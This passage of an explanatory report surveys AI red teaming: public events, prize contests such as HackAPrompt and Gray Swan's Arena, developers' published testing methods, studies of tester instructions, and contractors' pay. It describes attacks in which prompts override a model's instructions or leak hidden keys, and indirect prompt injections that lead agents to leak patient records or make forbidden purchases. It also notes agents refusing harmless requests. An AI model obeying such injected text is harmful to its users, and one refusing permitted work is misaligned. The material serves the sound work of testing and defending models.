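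The organisers then drew a team from the 30 highest scorers and took it to CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security held in Arlington, Virginia, that October. Four organisations had applied to have their systems attacked, and all four systems were office software that used generative AI. The testers split into two teams and looked for failures in six risk categories from NIST's guidance on generative AI. They also judged whether those categories were useful for guiding tests.

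The public has never seen the findings. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reported that about 40 testers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards in two days. The government reportedly held the results back for political reasons, even as new federal guidelines called for this kind of testing. NIST and its parent, the Commerce Department, did not comment. Kennedy and colleagues describe their partner at CAMLIS only as an undisclosed part of the US government. They call the results scientifically significant, but their short paper lists none of them.

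In November 2025 NIST published *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the procedure for the wider pilot. Five organisations had submitted seven applications to that pilot. The paper does not replace the missing findings, without which nobody can tell whether the 139 are separate weaknesses or variations on a few, and the owners of similar software cannot check their own products.

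Humane Intelligence also ran an exercise for Singapore's government in November and December 2024. More than 350 people in nine countries tested AI models for bias in English and regional languages, according to Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025).

### Paying for success: HackAPrompt

Prize contests developed alongside these events but had different aims. Organisers set a target, offered money, and let people attack the target for as long as they liked.

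HackAPrompt, an early and very large prize contest, took place in 2023. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports that it collected more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people in more than 50 countries. In each of ten challenges, a model had an ordinary task, such as translating a sentence or suggesting a film title, and contestants had to make it print a fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. They could work in teams of up to four and submit up to 500 entries a day. Prizes totaled $37,500, including $5,000 in cash and $7,000 in sponsors' credits for first place.

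The target phrase in HackAPrompt was harmless, so nobody generated anything dangerous, and a computer could check every answer. Contestants also did not need to know how to recognise harm, whereas at DEF CON a person had to decide whether an answer about voting rights was false and could mislead someone. HackAPrompt tested only whether contestants could override a model's instructions. They solved nine of the ten challenges within the first few days, although the organisers had thought their prompts were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have no solution.

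The scoring shows how strongly prizes direct people's effort. For each challenge a contestant beat, the score was

difficulty × (a fixed maximum − length of the prompt),

doubled if the model was ChatGPT, which had proved the hardest target in trials. In the paper's worked example, a prompt of 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) that beat ChatGPT on a challenge of difficulty 3 earned 2 × 3 × (10,000 − 500) = 57,000 points. The organisers had expected an older model, GPT-3, to attract the most attempts, because it was the default and had fewer defences. Only 10 per cent of the prompts on the practice page went to it. About half went to ChatGPT, where points counted double, and 41 per cent to a third model, Flan, which had its own $2,000 prize. As the deadline approached, prompts also got shorter.

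Only 7.7 per cent of the prompts on the practice page worked, compared with 83.2 per cent of those that contestants formally submitted. The models and challenges were the same, but the rates differed because people practised first and then submitted their best work. Anyone who quotes a contest's success rate should say whether it is closer to a rate for practice attempts or one for final submissions.

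### Gray Swan's Arena

Gray Swan, a Pittsburgh security company founded by computer scientists from Carnegie Mellon University, built an ongoing business around prize contests. *Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship 2024* (Dziemian, 2024) advertised the company's first competition in September 2024, offering $40,000 in bounties and priority for jobs and internships there. By Gray Swan's count, 631 people made 100,000 attempts against 25 models and submitted about 10,000 jailbreaks. The company then launched the Arena, a permanent website for such contests.

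Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, later recalled that contestants had broken some models from Chinese laboratories within minutes in that first contest. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but clever contestants could usually break those within about a day.

The next big contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, tested agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks as well as chat. The UK government's AI Security Institute sponsored it together with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports almost 2,000 participants, about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes against 22 models, with $171,800 in prizes. Gray Swan wrote 44 simulated scenarios in which an agent might, for example, leak a patient's records or buy something its rules forbade. Contestants did not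 know which company's model they were attacking. AI systems judged the attempts, and government experts settled appeals that needed a closer look. On 2 April, Gray Swan (2025) announced that the US AI Safety Institute had joined the UK institute as a judge.

Contestants got every model to break its rules on every kind of behaviour they had to elicit. Zou and colleagues reported a success rate of 12.7 per cent, which they calculated by dividing successes by the number of sessions contestants held with agents. One session could contain many attempts, and the 62,000 successes were about 3.4 per cent of the 1.8 million attempts. Measured per session, attacks typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7 per cent of the time, while indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in material the agent reads, succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time.

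The researchers also tried attacks written for one model on the others. Attacks that had beaten a tough model tended to work on weaker ones too, which is a good reason to pay skilled people to keep attacking the hardest targets. Zou and colleagues kept 4,700 of the best attacks as a private test for later models.

#### What the money buys

This was cheap for the sponsors. The prizes came to less than 10 cents an attempt, whereas Anthropic paid its crowd about $1.50 an attack in 2022, although each of those attacks was a whole conversation. The contestants carried the risk, since Gray Swan did not divide the prize fund equally, and even an equal share would have been only about $86 each.

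Even a contest open to the whole world gets a large part of its results from a few people. In Gray Swan's table of results, the eight people who came third to tenth recorded 7,107 successful breaks, more than a tenth of the total. They won between about $2,600 and $9,300 each for up to a month's work. Similarly, about 50 of the 324 workers in Anthropic's earlier crowd wrote most of the attacks.

The organisers tried to spread the rewards. *Agent Red Teaming*, Gray Swan's rules for the contest, set aside $100 for each of the first 50 newcomers to break a model, and $10,000 for people who found agents refusing harmless requests. A developer can easily make a model look safe by having it refuse everything, and a contest that pays only for breaks would miss this. But $25,800 went to bonuses for being first to break a model on every target in a round, which favour experienced participants.

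By June 2025, Gray Swan had paid more than $370,000 in prizes and hired over ten contestants as contractors, as well as several full-time staff (Gray Swan, 2025). It also began running weekly practice challenges to bring in more people. That August it ran a small contest at DEF CON. According to Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33*, visitors could follow a link on a sticker to attack a single anonymous model over five days.

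### Fewer people for harder work

Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with its largest contest so far, devoted to indirect prompt injection. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes, and new scenarios came out each week until 2 November. Fredrikson told Fortune that fewer people were now both able and willing to do this work (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). Fooling a chatbot took only words, but attacking an agent may mean building a web page or a forum post for it to find, and setting up the test environment has become a technical job. Developers have also made their models much harder to break.

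The Arena's Discord community had grown to about 15,000 people. Fredrikson told Kahn that his team had worked hard to keep it engaged. "If we hadn't, it definitely would be shrinking," he said.

Fredrikson did not think the field had closed to outsiders. The top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. He thought an undergraduate from a non-technical subject could go from complete beginner to "pretty competent" without years of experience. The new site has training certificates, easier challenges that stay open between contests, and a way for top performers to join paid testing projects.

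The numbers from earlier contests partly fit his account. The units in this table differ, since a DEF CON conversation contained several messages and an Arena attempt might be a single message.

| Event | People | Conversations or attempts | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 31, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 | 8 |
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | over 2,800 | over 600,000 | about 210 |
| Gray Swan's first contest, 2024 | 631 | 100,000 | about 160 |
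| Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | almost 2,000 | 1.8 million | about 900 |
| Gray Swan's indirect injection contest, results March 2026 | 464 | over 272,000 | about 590 |

The last row comes from *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). Attackers in that contest had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and less than a quarter as many people entered as in 2025. Contestants still broke all 13 models. The difficulty might explain the drop in entrants, but so could a different prize fund, a narrower task or boredom.

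The size of a community is an even poorer guide to how many people can do the work. Gray Swan's sales page, *Test Safety at Scale*, puts the Arena at more than 23,000 people, not 15,000. In another public contest, described in HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, 504 people registered and 217 took part. Almost all the active teams finished the introductory task, and about a third finished the last one.

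Fredrikson's remarks also contrast with his company's publicity. The press release listed in Gray Swan's *Latest News* on the day of the relaunch promised to make red teaming "more accessible to people of all backgrounds". In 2025, Gray Swan had told newcomers that writers, lawyers and students could do well without coding "like a pro". Other companies still advertise the same way. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) announced a $100,000 contest that August for anyone who could type. These statements can all be true if beginners can start easily but struggle to reach the level needed to break the newest agents. Fredrikson says roughly this, and he is in a good position to know. He also sells access to people with that skill, so he has some reason to stress how rare they are.

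### Who chooses the targets

Public events and prize contests both depend on the companies under test. At DEF CON 31, Humane Intelligence designed the challenges in what Chowdhury called an equal partnership with the companies, the White House and civil society groups. At CAMLIS, the owners volunteered the four systems that were tested. Gray Swan offers AI laboratories contests aimed at particular models and risks, and the laboratories pay for the prizes. The paper on its indirect injection contest, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from the British and American governments and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models such a contest would be likely to test.

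The fullest criticism of this arrangement is *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, a report by Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues for two research groups, Data & Society and the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance. The researchers interviewed 26 people and observed three public events. They found an imbalance of power, in which the public may test systems that companies have already built but has no say during development. They ask, "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" They also think writing prompts is too narrow a task. Red teams in the armed forces and in computer security often find weaknesses in how an organisation works, which a visitor cannot see through a chat window.

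Singh and colleagues still value public events as a way to teach people how AI fails. The organisers claim broader benefits. Kennedy and colleagues argue that developers' own teams tend to use the developer's categories of harm and are often not diverse enough, and that partnering with a public body helps civil society set the agenda. They add that small companies building on other firms' models get testing they could not otherwise afford. These arguments are sensible, but the CAMLIS exercise is an awkward example because it had a public partner and its findings were never released.

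Gray Swan and its government partners defend contests on different grounds. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), points out that a fixed set of attacks soon becomes outdated because developers learn to block it while real attackers adapt. A contest gives evaluators attackers who also adapt. CAISI helped with the analysis and will receive data from the contest for its own testing.

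Sponsorship did not prevent results that were unflattering to the companies. Zou and colleagues reported that every model failed, and they published attack success rates for named models, which the DEF CON organisers had not done. By December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* was publishing safety results for 78 models, using attacks from 19 Arena contests. A reader can learn much more about a particular company's product from these results than from the DEF CON data. Sponsors are more likely to influence which problems the contests leave out. A company has little reason to pay strangers to find out whether its chatbot treats two groups of customers differently, and unequal treatment is harder to score than a forbidden purchase.

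Gray Swan also runs private arenas for AI laboratories, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements before they start. The models in these arenas sometimes have their safeguards removed. Fredrikson told Kahn that models on the public Arena always have their safeguards in place.

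## How the companies' published methods compare

Outsiders can watch contests and public events, but most AI safety testing still happens inside individual organisations, according to *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026). Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded Microsoft's AI Red Team, published the post on the company's security blog. To learn about internal testing, outsiders depend on what the organisations choose to publish, mainly methods papers, blog posts and the system cards that come with new models.

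### Microsoft's path from security to safety

Microsoft says it established its AI Red Team in 2018. CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026), which draws on an interview with Siva Kumar, gives the year as 2019. The 2018 date is more likely because Siva Kumar gave it himself in a 2025 SC Media column, *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*.

The team began as a security operation, looking for ordinary software vulnerabilities and for ways to alter an input, such as a picture, so that a machine-learning system would misread it. In 2020 Microsoft released Counterfit, a free tool that automated security tests of AI systems, and worked with the nonprofit MITRE and others on a public catalogue of attacks. Siva Kumar told CSO Online that very few people did this work at the time.

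Microsoft's testers got access to GPT-4 before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and found that their tools, procedures and list of known failures no longer worked. They had to redefine who the attacker was and what counted as damage. Siva Kumar said that in 2019 he would have described his job as imitating hostile states and persistent hacking groups. His team still does that, but it also imitates "a teenager with a potty mouth", meaning someone with no particular expertise but plenty of time and imagination.

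Other groups at Microsoft had been studying whether AI could harm people even when nobody broke into it. According to Microsoft, the groups began working together and added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. By 2025, according to Siva Kumar's column, team members were fluent in 17 languages, and their fields included neuroscience, bioweapons and social psychology. Some had Ivy League degrees, some had not graduated from college, and some had been in prison.

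These appointments are good evidence of what Microsoft thought it lacked. But none of these accounts compares what the different specialists found, so the appointments are weak evidence that a psychologist finds failures a security engineer would miss.

### What Microsoft learned from 100 products

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of the work of Microsoft's AI red team. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. Apps and features made up 45 per cent of the products and models on their own 24 per cent, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The rest were plugins and copilots (Microsoft's name for AI assistants).

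The team describes each attack in five parts: the system, the actor (the person the tester is imitating), the techniques, the weakness and the impact. For example, the system might be an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer (the actor) sends a message with hidden instructions (the technique), the assistant cannot reliably tell its owner's instructions from a stranger's text (the weakness), and it shows the user a malicious link (the impact). The actor can also be someone using the system innocently. Bullwinkel and colleagues think it is probably worse when a system harms such a person than when it produces the same content for someone who worked to get it.

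They advise planners to start with the impact and work backwards. The same model may be used to write fiction and to summarise patient records, but the second use deserves more of the testers' time. Planners can also drop tests that don't apply to the system. For example, encoded instructions cannot work as an attack on a small model that cannot read encoded text.

Several of the team's findings show how simple an attack can be. One model usually refused illegal requests written as text but often complied when the same requests appeared in an image. In another operation, the team combined several handwritten prompt injections to extract users' private data. In a third case, an attacker could have reached internal systems through an outdated component in a video-processing service, a flaw that a tester would not have found by only typing questions into a chat window.

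#### Where the team needed other experts

Microsoft's testers use PyRIT, their own free software, to generate variations of an attack, run them in bulk and score the replies. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that AI scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but is less reliable on medicine, cybersecurity or weapons. In several operations, the team had to ask subject experts to assess content that neither its members nor a language model could evaluate.

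The team has also tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, including someone who has lost a relative and someone who talks of self-harm. In January 2025 it was still writing guidelines for these tests, with help from experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines give examples of acceptable and risky replies so that testers without clinical training can compare a chatbot's answers with them.

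One result suggests that developers don't always need to test separately in every language. The team tested Phi-3.5, a family of small Microsoft models, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The models' final stage of training was only in English, yet their refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other languages. But all four languages are well represented online, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wanted further work on languages with less text. Using a translated test also means assuming that people in different countries find the same things harmful.

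Another lesson has not held up well as a general rule. When the team tested Phi-3, an earlier model family, it found that larger models followed instructions better, which could make them easier to jailbreak. Siva Kumar's column makes the same point more broadly. But in September 2026, OpenAI described its most capable broadly released model as also its most resistant to jailbreaks, after new training designed to make it so.

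Bullwinkel and colleagues do not expect anyone to finish this work, and they recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair to make attacks cost more than they are worth. Their five case studies are useful examples of what can go wrong, but Microsoft chose them from more than 80 operations. Readers therefore cannot use them to work out how often each kind of failure occurs, or which kind of tester found most of the failures.

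### The External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA, on 27 July 2026. Siva Kumar justified it by arguing that many of the most serious failures call for specialist knowledge, several languages or an understanding of a region, and that no internal team has all of these.

The alliance has two parts. The first is a set of unrestricted gifts from Microsoft to 18 university laboratories on six continents. Some of these laboratories study how people can attack or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI can help defenders. The second is a network of specialists who will join Microsoft's red-team operations when these require a particular language, cultural background or technical expertise.

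An unrestricted gift leaves researchers free to choose their questions, and Siva Kumar writes that Microsoft did not want to steer them towards product requirements. But it gives them no right to test a Microsoft product before release, and the announcement does not give the amounts or the terms on which specialists in the network will work. A laboratory that hopes for a second gift also has some reason to stay on good terms with the donor.

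Balaraman Ravindran, who heads an AI centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, expects the partnership to draw attention to local risks in places with few resources. The network is more likely than the gifts to show whether local knowledge changes what a red team finds, because its members will work on the same systems as Microsoft's staff. To make that comparison possible, Microsoft would have to record and publish who found what.

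### OpenAI's white paper, step by step

In November 2024, OpenAI published a paper by Ahmad and colleagues on its work with outside testers, whom it had used for major releases since DALL-E 2. The paper divides a testing campaign into four steps.

To choose testers, OpenAI's staff first decide which risks matter most, using early test results, past policy problems and how they expect people to use the system. For each area, they try to ask what the risk is, who might suffer from it and who might cause it, then look for people suited to those questions. For DALL-E 3, an image generator, that meant people who understood misleading images and bias in how pictures represent people. The company also considers testers' education, gender, age, location and language.

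Insiders usually draw up the list of risks because they know the model best, but outsiders can add to it once testing begins. The paper acknowledges the value of outside perspectives but does not say how often a tester's suggestion changed a campaign's scope.

Companies decide which version of a system testers can use. They might provide an early model with no safeguards, a later one with some of them, a nearly finished system or the released product. Testing an early model shows what it can do without safeguards, but the model is awkward to use, and its failures may disappear before release. Tests of the released product cover every safeguard, including account monitoring, but the public already has access by then.

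OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages between them, tested several versions of GPT-4o in four phases from early March to late June 2024. Ten of them began with an early version still in development. The testers used an internal tool in the first three phases and the full iPhone app in the last.

*Instructions and tools.* When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it often gives testers open-ended instructions. For known risks, it may specify the subject, the imagined attacker and the format of the results. Testers may also use different tools. Programmers can run many tests through a direct connection to the model, a chat window encourages free exploration, and a data-labelling screen leads people through fixed tasks. Experts in medicine or law who cannot program are at a disadvantage when using the direct connection.

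A typical red teaming report contains the prompt and the reply, the category of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for it. OpenAI's staff then check whether the reply broke an existing policy and, if no policy covers it, decide whether to write one. If the testers and the company disagree about what is acceptable, the company's view prevails.

In the last step, a company can turn one person's discovery into a permanent test. After outsiders found gaps in DALL-E 3's safeguards against misleading, sexual and self-harm images, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs. A GPT-4 classifier then checked whether the language model that passes requests to DALL-E 3 had refused or rewritten them properly. This saves later testers from repeating the work by hand, although the larger set still reflects the interests of the people who wrote the first prompts. Having a mixed group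 of testers brought a modest but concrete benefit for GPT-4o, because OpenAI reused recordings of their varied voices and accents to test how well the model handled different speakers.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of testing is expensive, that its results go out of date, and that the work can harm the people who do it. Testers with research or business interests also gain an advantage from seeing a model early. As models improve, people need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous. If that is right, the supply of qualified testers shrinks as the need for them grows. The authors hope that better automation will leave people free for the most valuable work, and they call for outsiders to set thresholds and procedures that hold developers accountable for what testing finds.

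### Anthropic's catalogue of methods

Anthropic published *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* in June 2024, five months before OpenAI's paper. It listed the kinds of campaign Anthropic had tried and what each was good for, while OpenAI's paper explained how to run one kind.

On subjects its usage policy covers, Anthropic worked with specialist organisations such as Thorn (child safety) and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (elections). For national security, it consulted experts on weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that act on their own. It also used crowdworkers, took part in the DEF CON event, and had outsiders test how its models handled images. Most red teaming was done in English and from an American point of view, so the company joined a project with Singapore's government that tested Anthropic's models in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil.

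Anthropic automated red teaming by having one model write attacks, training another on the results to resist them, and repeating the process. The company also described how to turn an expert's hunch about a risk into a measurement. The expert explores the risk by hand and writes down what a bad answer looks like, a language model produces hundreds or thousands of variations, and the developer runs the set on each new model. OpenAI arrived at much the same procedure.

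Anthropic identified the lack of common practice as the main limitation. Two developers might test for the same threat with different techniques, or use the same technique in different ways, and nobody could then say whose model was safer. Both companies' papers leave this problem unsolved because they let the developer choose the testers, the model version and the threshold for concern.

### Google and Meta

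In July 2023 Google described its AI Red Team as closely related to its ordinary security red team, with added AI expertise. It listed six kinds of attack, including hostile prompts, model theft and training data poisoning. The list covers a broader range of attacks than most chatbot testing does, and is closer to how Microsoft's team began.

Google's 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5 describes testing by outside groups with expertise in societal, cyber and weapons risks. They tested the model for several weeks through a connection that let them see only its answers. Some worked full time and others one to three days a week. They designed their own tests and wrote their reports independently of Google DeepMind, so they had more control than testers who follow a developer's list of questions.

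Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 describes a red team of specialists in cybersecurity, machine learning and harmful content, along with people who knew the problems of particular countries and languages. Experts inside and outside Meta helped define the risks. Meta repeated the red teaming during development and added its findings to its training data and standard tests.

### What the 2026 system cards add

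Automation has become far more prominent since those papers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, a family of AI attackers that OpenAI uses both to train and to test its models. Training and testing with the same attacker could produce a model that resists only that attacker, so half the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker not used in training. In other tests, the attackers adapted over several messages, and OpenAI counted the model as successful only if it withstood every attempt within a given budget. This is a sensible way to handle comparisons of success rates when one attacker gets more tries than another.

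Astra withstood 99.79 per cent of hidden prompt injections from OpenAI's automated tester, up from 96.23 per cent. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would succeed at least once about 19 per cent of the time, down from 98 per cent. An attacker who could make thousands of attempts would still have a good chance of succeeding.

People still take part in the process. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company continued its internal and external red teaming and reruns old jailbreaks on the new model. OpenAI also worked with Gray Swan on external tests of prompt injection, and some of its hardest safety tests use requests that human red teamers wrote.

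Anthropic relies on experts most where fixed tests are no longer informative. An Anthropic system card from the spring of 2026 reports on expert red teaming for biological risks and on two uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. In June, Anthropic reported internal and external red teaming of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to a weaker model. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later card, complains that the assessment of the most serious risks has drifted from formal tests towards "vibe checks" because models keep getting top marks on the tests. Expert judgement may then be the best evidence left, but it is hard for anyone else to check.

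The table compares the five companies' published methods. The entries for Google and Meta come from their 2023 and 2024 accounts, and both companies may have changed their methods since.

| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Permanent AI Red Team, subject experts, specialist network from 2026 | Staff, invited experts, Gray Swan | Staff, outside experts; crowdworkers and public events up to 2024 | AI Red Team, outside expert groups | Staff specialists, outside experts |
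| How the company chooses them | Technical, scientific, language and cultural knowledge | Fit with risks that staff rank first, plus language and background | Knowledge of a policy area, threat or region | Expertise in a risk area | Expertise in security, harmful content or a particular country |
| Model version | Models and complete products | Anything from early versions to the released product | Includes the model with its cyber safeguards on (2026) | Model through a connection that shows only answers | Models in development |
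| Time allowed | Hundreds of hours on Bing Chat (2023) | About four months for GPT-4o (2024) | Over 150 hours with biosecurity specialists (2023) | Several weeks, full time or part time | Repeated rounds, no hours given |
| Instructions | Start from a possible harm and work back | Open for new risks, structured for known ones | Free exploration by experts, then standard tests | Outside groups design their own | Risk categories drawn up with experts |
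| Form of report | System, actor, techniques, weakness, impact | Prompt, reply, category, severity, reasons | Expert findings, which become repeatable tests | Reports by the outside groups | Additions to training data and tests |
| Role of automation | PyRIT varies attacks and scores simple replies | GPT-Red attacks models in training and testing | Models write attacks and resist them; automated tests | Some outside groups built automated tests | Models write extra attacks for training |
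| Left undisclosed | Total findings, hours per operation | Testers' pay and total cost | Cost of expert work, details of dangerous findings | Names of the outside groups | Team size, full findings |

The five companies' methods are similar mostly in outline. All five combine their own staff with outside experts and use models to increase the number of attacks. The companies publish the least about the differences that would affect the results, such as hours, access and instructions.

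### How little the exercises disclose

In a 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, two by Anthropic, and the DEF CON contest. The organisers had no common standard for what to report. Specific harmful examples were published from only three of the exercises, and a full set of attacks from only one, Anthropic's 2022 exercise with crowdworkers.

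None of the organisers published the full cost. They usually disclosed what crowdworkers earned, but not what they spent on experts or computing. This matters to anyone who wants to run a similar test without a developer's budget, and Feffer and colleagues point out that publishing a total would give attackers little help. Testing time ranged from about 30 to 50 minutes per task for crowdworkers and visitors to six or seven months before release in two cases.

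Every exercise found problems, and none led a developer to withhold the model. The developers may still have acted on the results by repairing the worst faults before release, but the reports often gave too little detail for readers to tell whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues also saw a conflict in who does the testing, because employees may never recommend stopping a release that their employer wants, and outsiders who might recommend it usually have no power to stop the release.

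The survey acknowledges that its choice of cases limits its conclusion. It relied on public reports, so it could describe only what companies had disclosed, and all six exercises date from 2023 or earlier. The Astra card and Microsoft's paper contain much more about method than most of those reports did, but they still do not provide the costs, full instructions and complete results that the survey called for.

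The survey ends with a list of questions for future organisers about who was on the team and why, what each person could use, what instructions they had, what the exercise cost and who must fix the problems. A developer could answer most of these without revealing any attacks.

### How instructions change the result

In November 2026, Feffer and colleagues tested how much one of those details matters. They began with the 228 exercises and methods in their review, whose instructions and settings differed in 13 ways. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and the time allowed ranged from half an hour to two weeks. Organisers sometimes published the full instructions, sometimes withheld them to prevent misuse, and sometimes mentioned red teaming without describing any instructions.

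The researchers then took five real sets of instructions for human testers, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, the UK's AI Security Institute and the South Korean university KAIST. They had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm: to people's autonomy, to their bodies and to their minds. The model wrote each of these at three levels of detail, naming only the broad kind of harm at the lowest level, a narrower type at the middle level, and a specific example as well at the highest. This produced 45 instruction sets.

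The researchers used AI agents in place of human testers. GLM-4.7-Flash wrote 100 attacks from each of the 45 instruction sets and refined them by a fixed automatic method. The researchers ran each attack against five open-weight models, making 22,500 attacks in total. Some replies failed for technical reasons, leaving 20,812 valid attacks. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored every reply on a ten-point scale, and a score of six or more counted as a success.

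#### What made attacks succeed

Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 per cent when they did not. When the instructions explicitly defined harm, attacks succeeded 15.1 per cent of the time, compared with 18.7 per cent without a definition. Feffer and colleagues suggest that an example gives the attacker a pattern to copy, while a definition sets a boundary and may prompt a refusal.

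Short instructions led to success 18.0 per cent of the time, medium ones 14.9 per cent and long ones 19.2 per cent. But after statistical adjustment for the other factors, short instructions did better than long ones.

The level of detail had a smaller effect overall, with success rates of 18.3 per cent at the lowest level, 16.1 in the middle and 17.3 at the highest. For harm to autonomy and physical harm, success fell as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 per cent and then rose to 22.7. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, success on physical harm dropped from 13.9 per cent with the vaguest wording to 5.3 per cent with the most specific. Naming a severe physical harm seems to have triggered the well-guarded model's refusals. An organiser who names the gravest danger precisely to make a test thorough may therefore find fewer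 failures.

#### Comparing the instructions with the model

The researchers also asked how large these effects were beside the effect of changing the target. They used a statistical model of the odds of success, where *p* is the chance that an attack works:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = instruction features + kind of harm + source text + target model

The last three terms let each harm, source text and target have its own baseline. The typical spread between targets was equivalent to multiplying the odds of success by about 1.31, which would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 21 per cent. The spread between kinds of harm was equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.24, which would raise the same rate to about 20 per cent. The kind of harm the organiser chose therefore mattered nearly as much as the model under attack.

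These figures describe typical differences, so swapping one model for another could matter far more or far less. They are also rough, because they come from only five targets and three kinds of harm. The features of the instructions explained about 6 per cent of the variation in whether an individual attack worked, and all the terms together explained only about 10 per cent.

#### How far the results reach

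The evidence about examples is weaker than the size of the difference suggests. In their experiment, Feffer and colleagues varied only the kind of harm and the level of detail. Whether the instructions contained examples or definitions depended on which organisation had written the original, and there were five originals. A text with examples also differed from the others in tone, rules and structure, any of which might have helped the attacker. The researchers acknowledge this and treat their findings on examples, definitions and length as observations.

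The analysis probably also made some differences look more certain than 45 sets of instructions can justify, because many attacks shared the same instructions and the analysis did not give each set its own baseline. The effect of definitions was close to the usual threshold for significance even without correcting for this.

The researchers repeated the work with a leading commercial model, first as the attacker and then as the target. The main patterns held both times, although the stronger attacker succeeded more often and the stronger target resisted better. So the results don't depend entirely on the small model that wrote the original attacks.

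The simulation results may not apply to people. A language model processes every word of its instructions, does not get bored or worry about pay, and has no experience of working in a hospital. A nurse might ignore a poor example and try something she has seen go wrong on a ward, while an anxious beginner might copy the example more closely than a model would. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace studies with human participants, and they hope theirs will encourage such studies.

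They recommend that developers publish their instructions along with their success rates, or at least describe the instructions under the 13 headings when releasing the text would be risky. Their own practice suggests that developers can do this without exposing any attacks. They included the 45 instruction sets in the paper's supplementary material but offer the raw attacks only on request, to researchers and the affected developers' safety teams.

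## Contractors, outsourced testers and their working conditions

Developers publish far more about their own red teams and invited experts than about the contractors who also attack AI models for them. Outsiders know about these testers mostly from job postings, journalists and a few interview studies.

The word "contractor" covers two kinds of worker. Some are self-employed and take hourly projects through an online company. Others are employees of an outsourcing firm and count as contractors only because the developer pays the firm rather than the workers. The difference matters when a project ends, because employees may have a union and a right to severance pay.

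### From the developer to the tester

Mercor, a San Francisco company, supplies self-employed specialists to AI laboratories. Three 19-year-olds founded it in 2023 to match foreign engineers with technology firms, but switched to supplying professionals who could produce training data after AI developers kept asking for them. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) that about 30,000 people work through Mercor each week, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have both been clients.

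One of these workers, a former journalist who uses the name Katya, came to Mercor through the recruiter Crossing Hurdles, which was advertising copywriting at $45 an hour or more. An AI program interviewed her. To start work she had to sign a contract, agree to a background check and install monitoring software on her computer. Her managers referred to the company that would use her work only as "the client". The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later, while she was saving to rent a flat.

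Katya wrote model answers for a chatbot rather than attacking it, but Mercor hires red teamers on similar terms. Its July 2026 job notice, *AI Safety Red Teamer*, offers $70 to $84 an hour for remote work. Applicants must live in Europe or the United States and have a degree and at least five years' experience in a field such as AI safety, cybersecurity or investigative journalism. Those hired work as independent contractors and choose their own hours, but Mercor's terms allow projects to end early.

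Mercor's *LLM Red Team Specialist* listing offers $60 to $90 an hour for finding where models fail at long, complicated tasks. Its *AI Red Team Specialist* listing, which covers jailbreaks and prompt injection, offers $50 to $111. In another listing, Mercor says that pay depends partly on the type of content and how sensitive it is, so some testers may earn more for working on the most unpleasant subjects.

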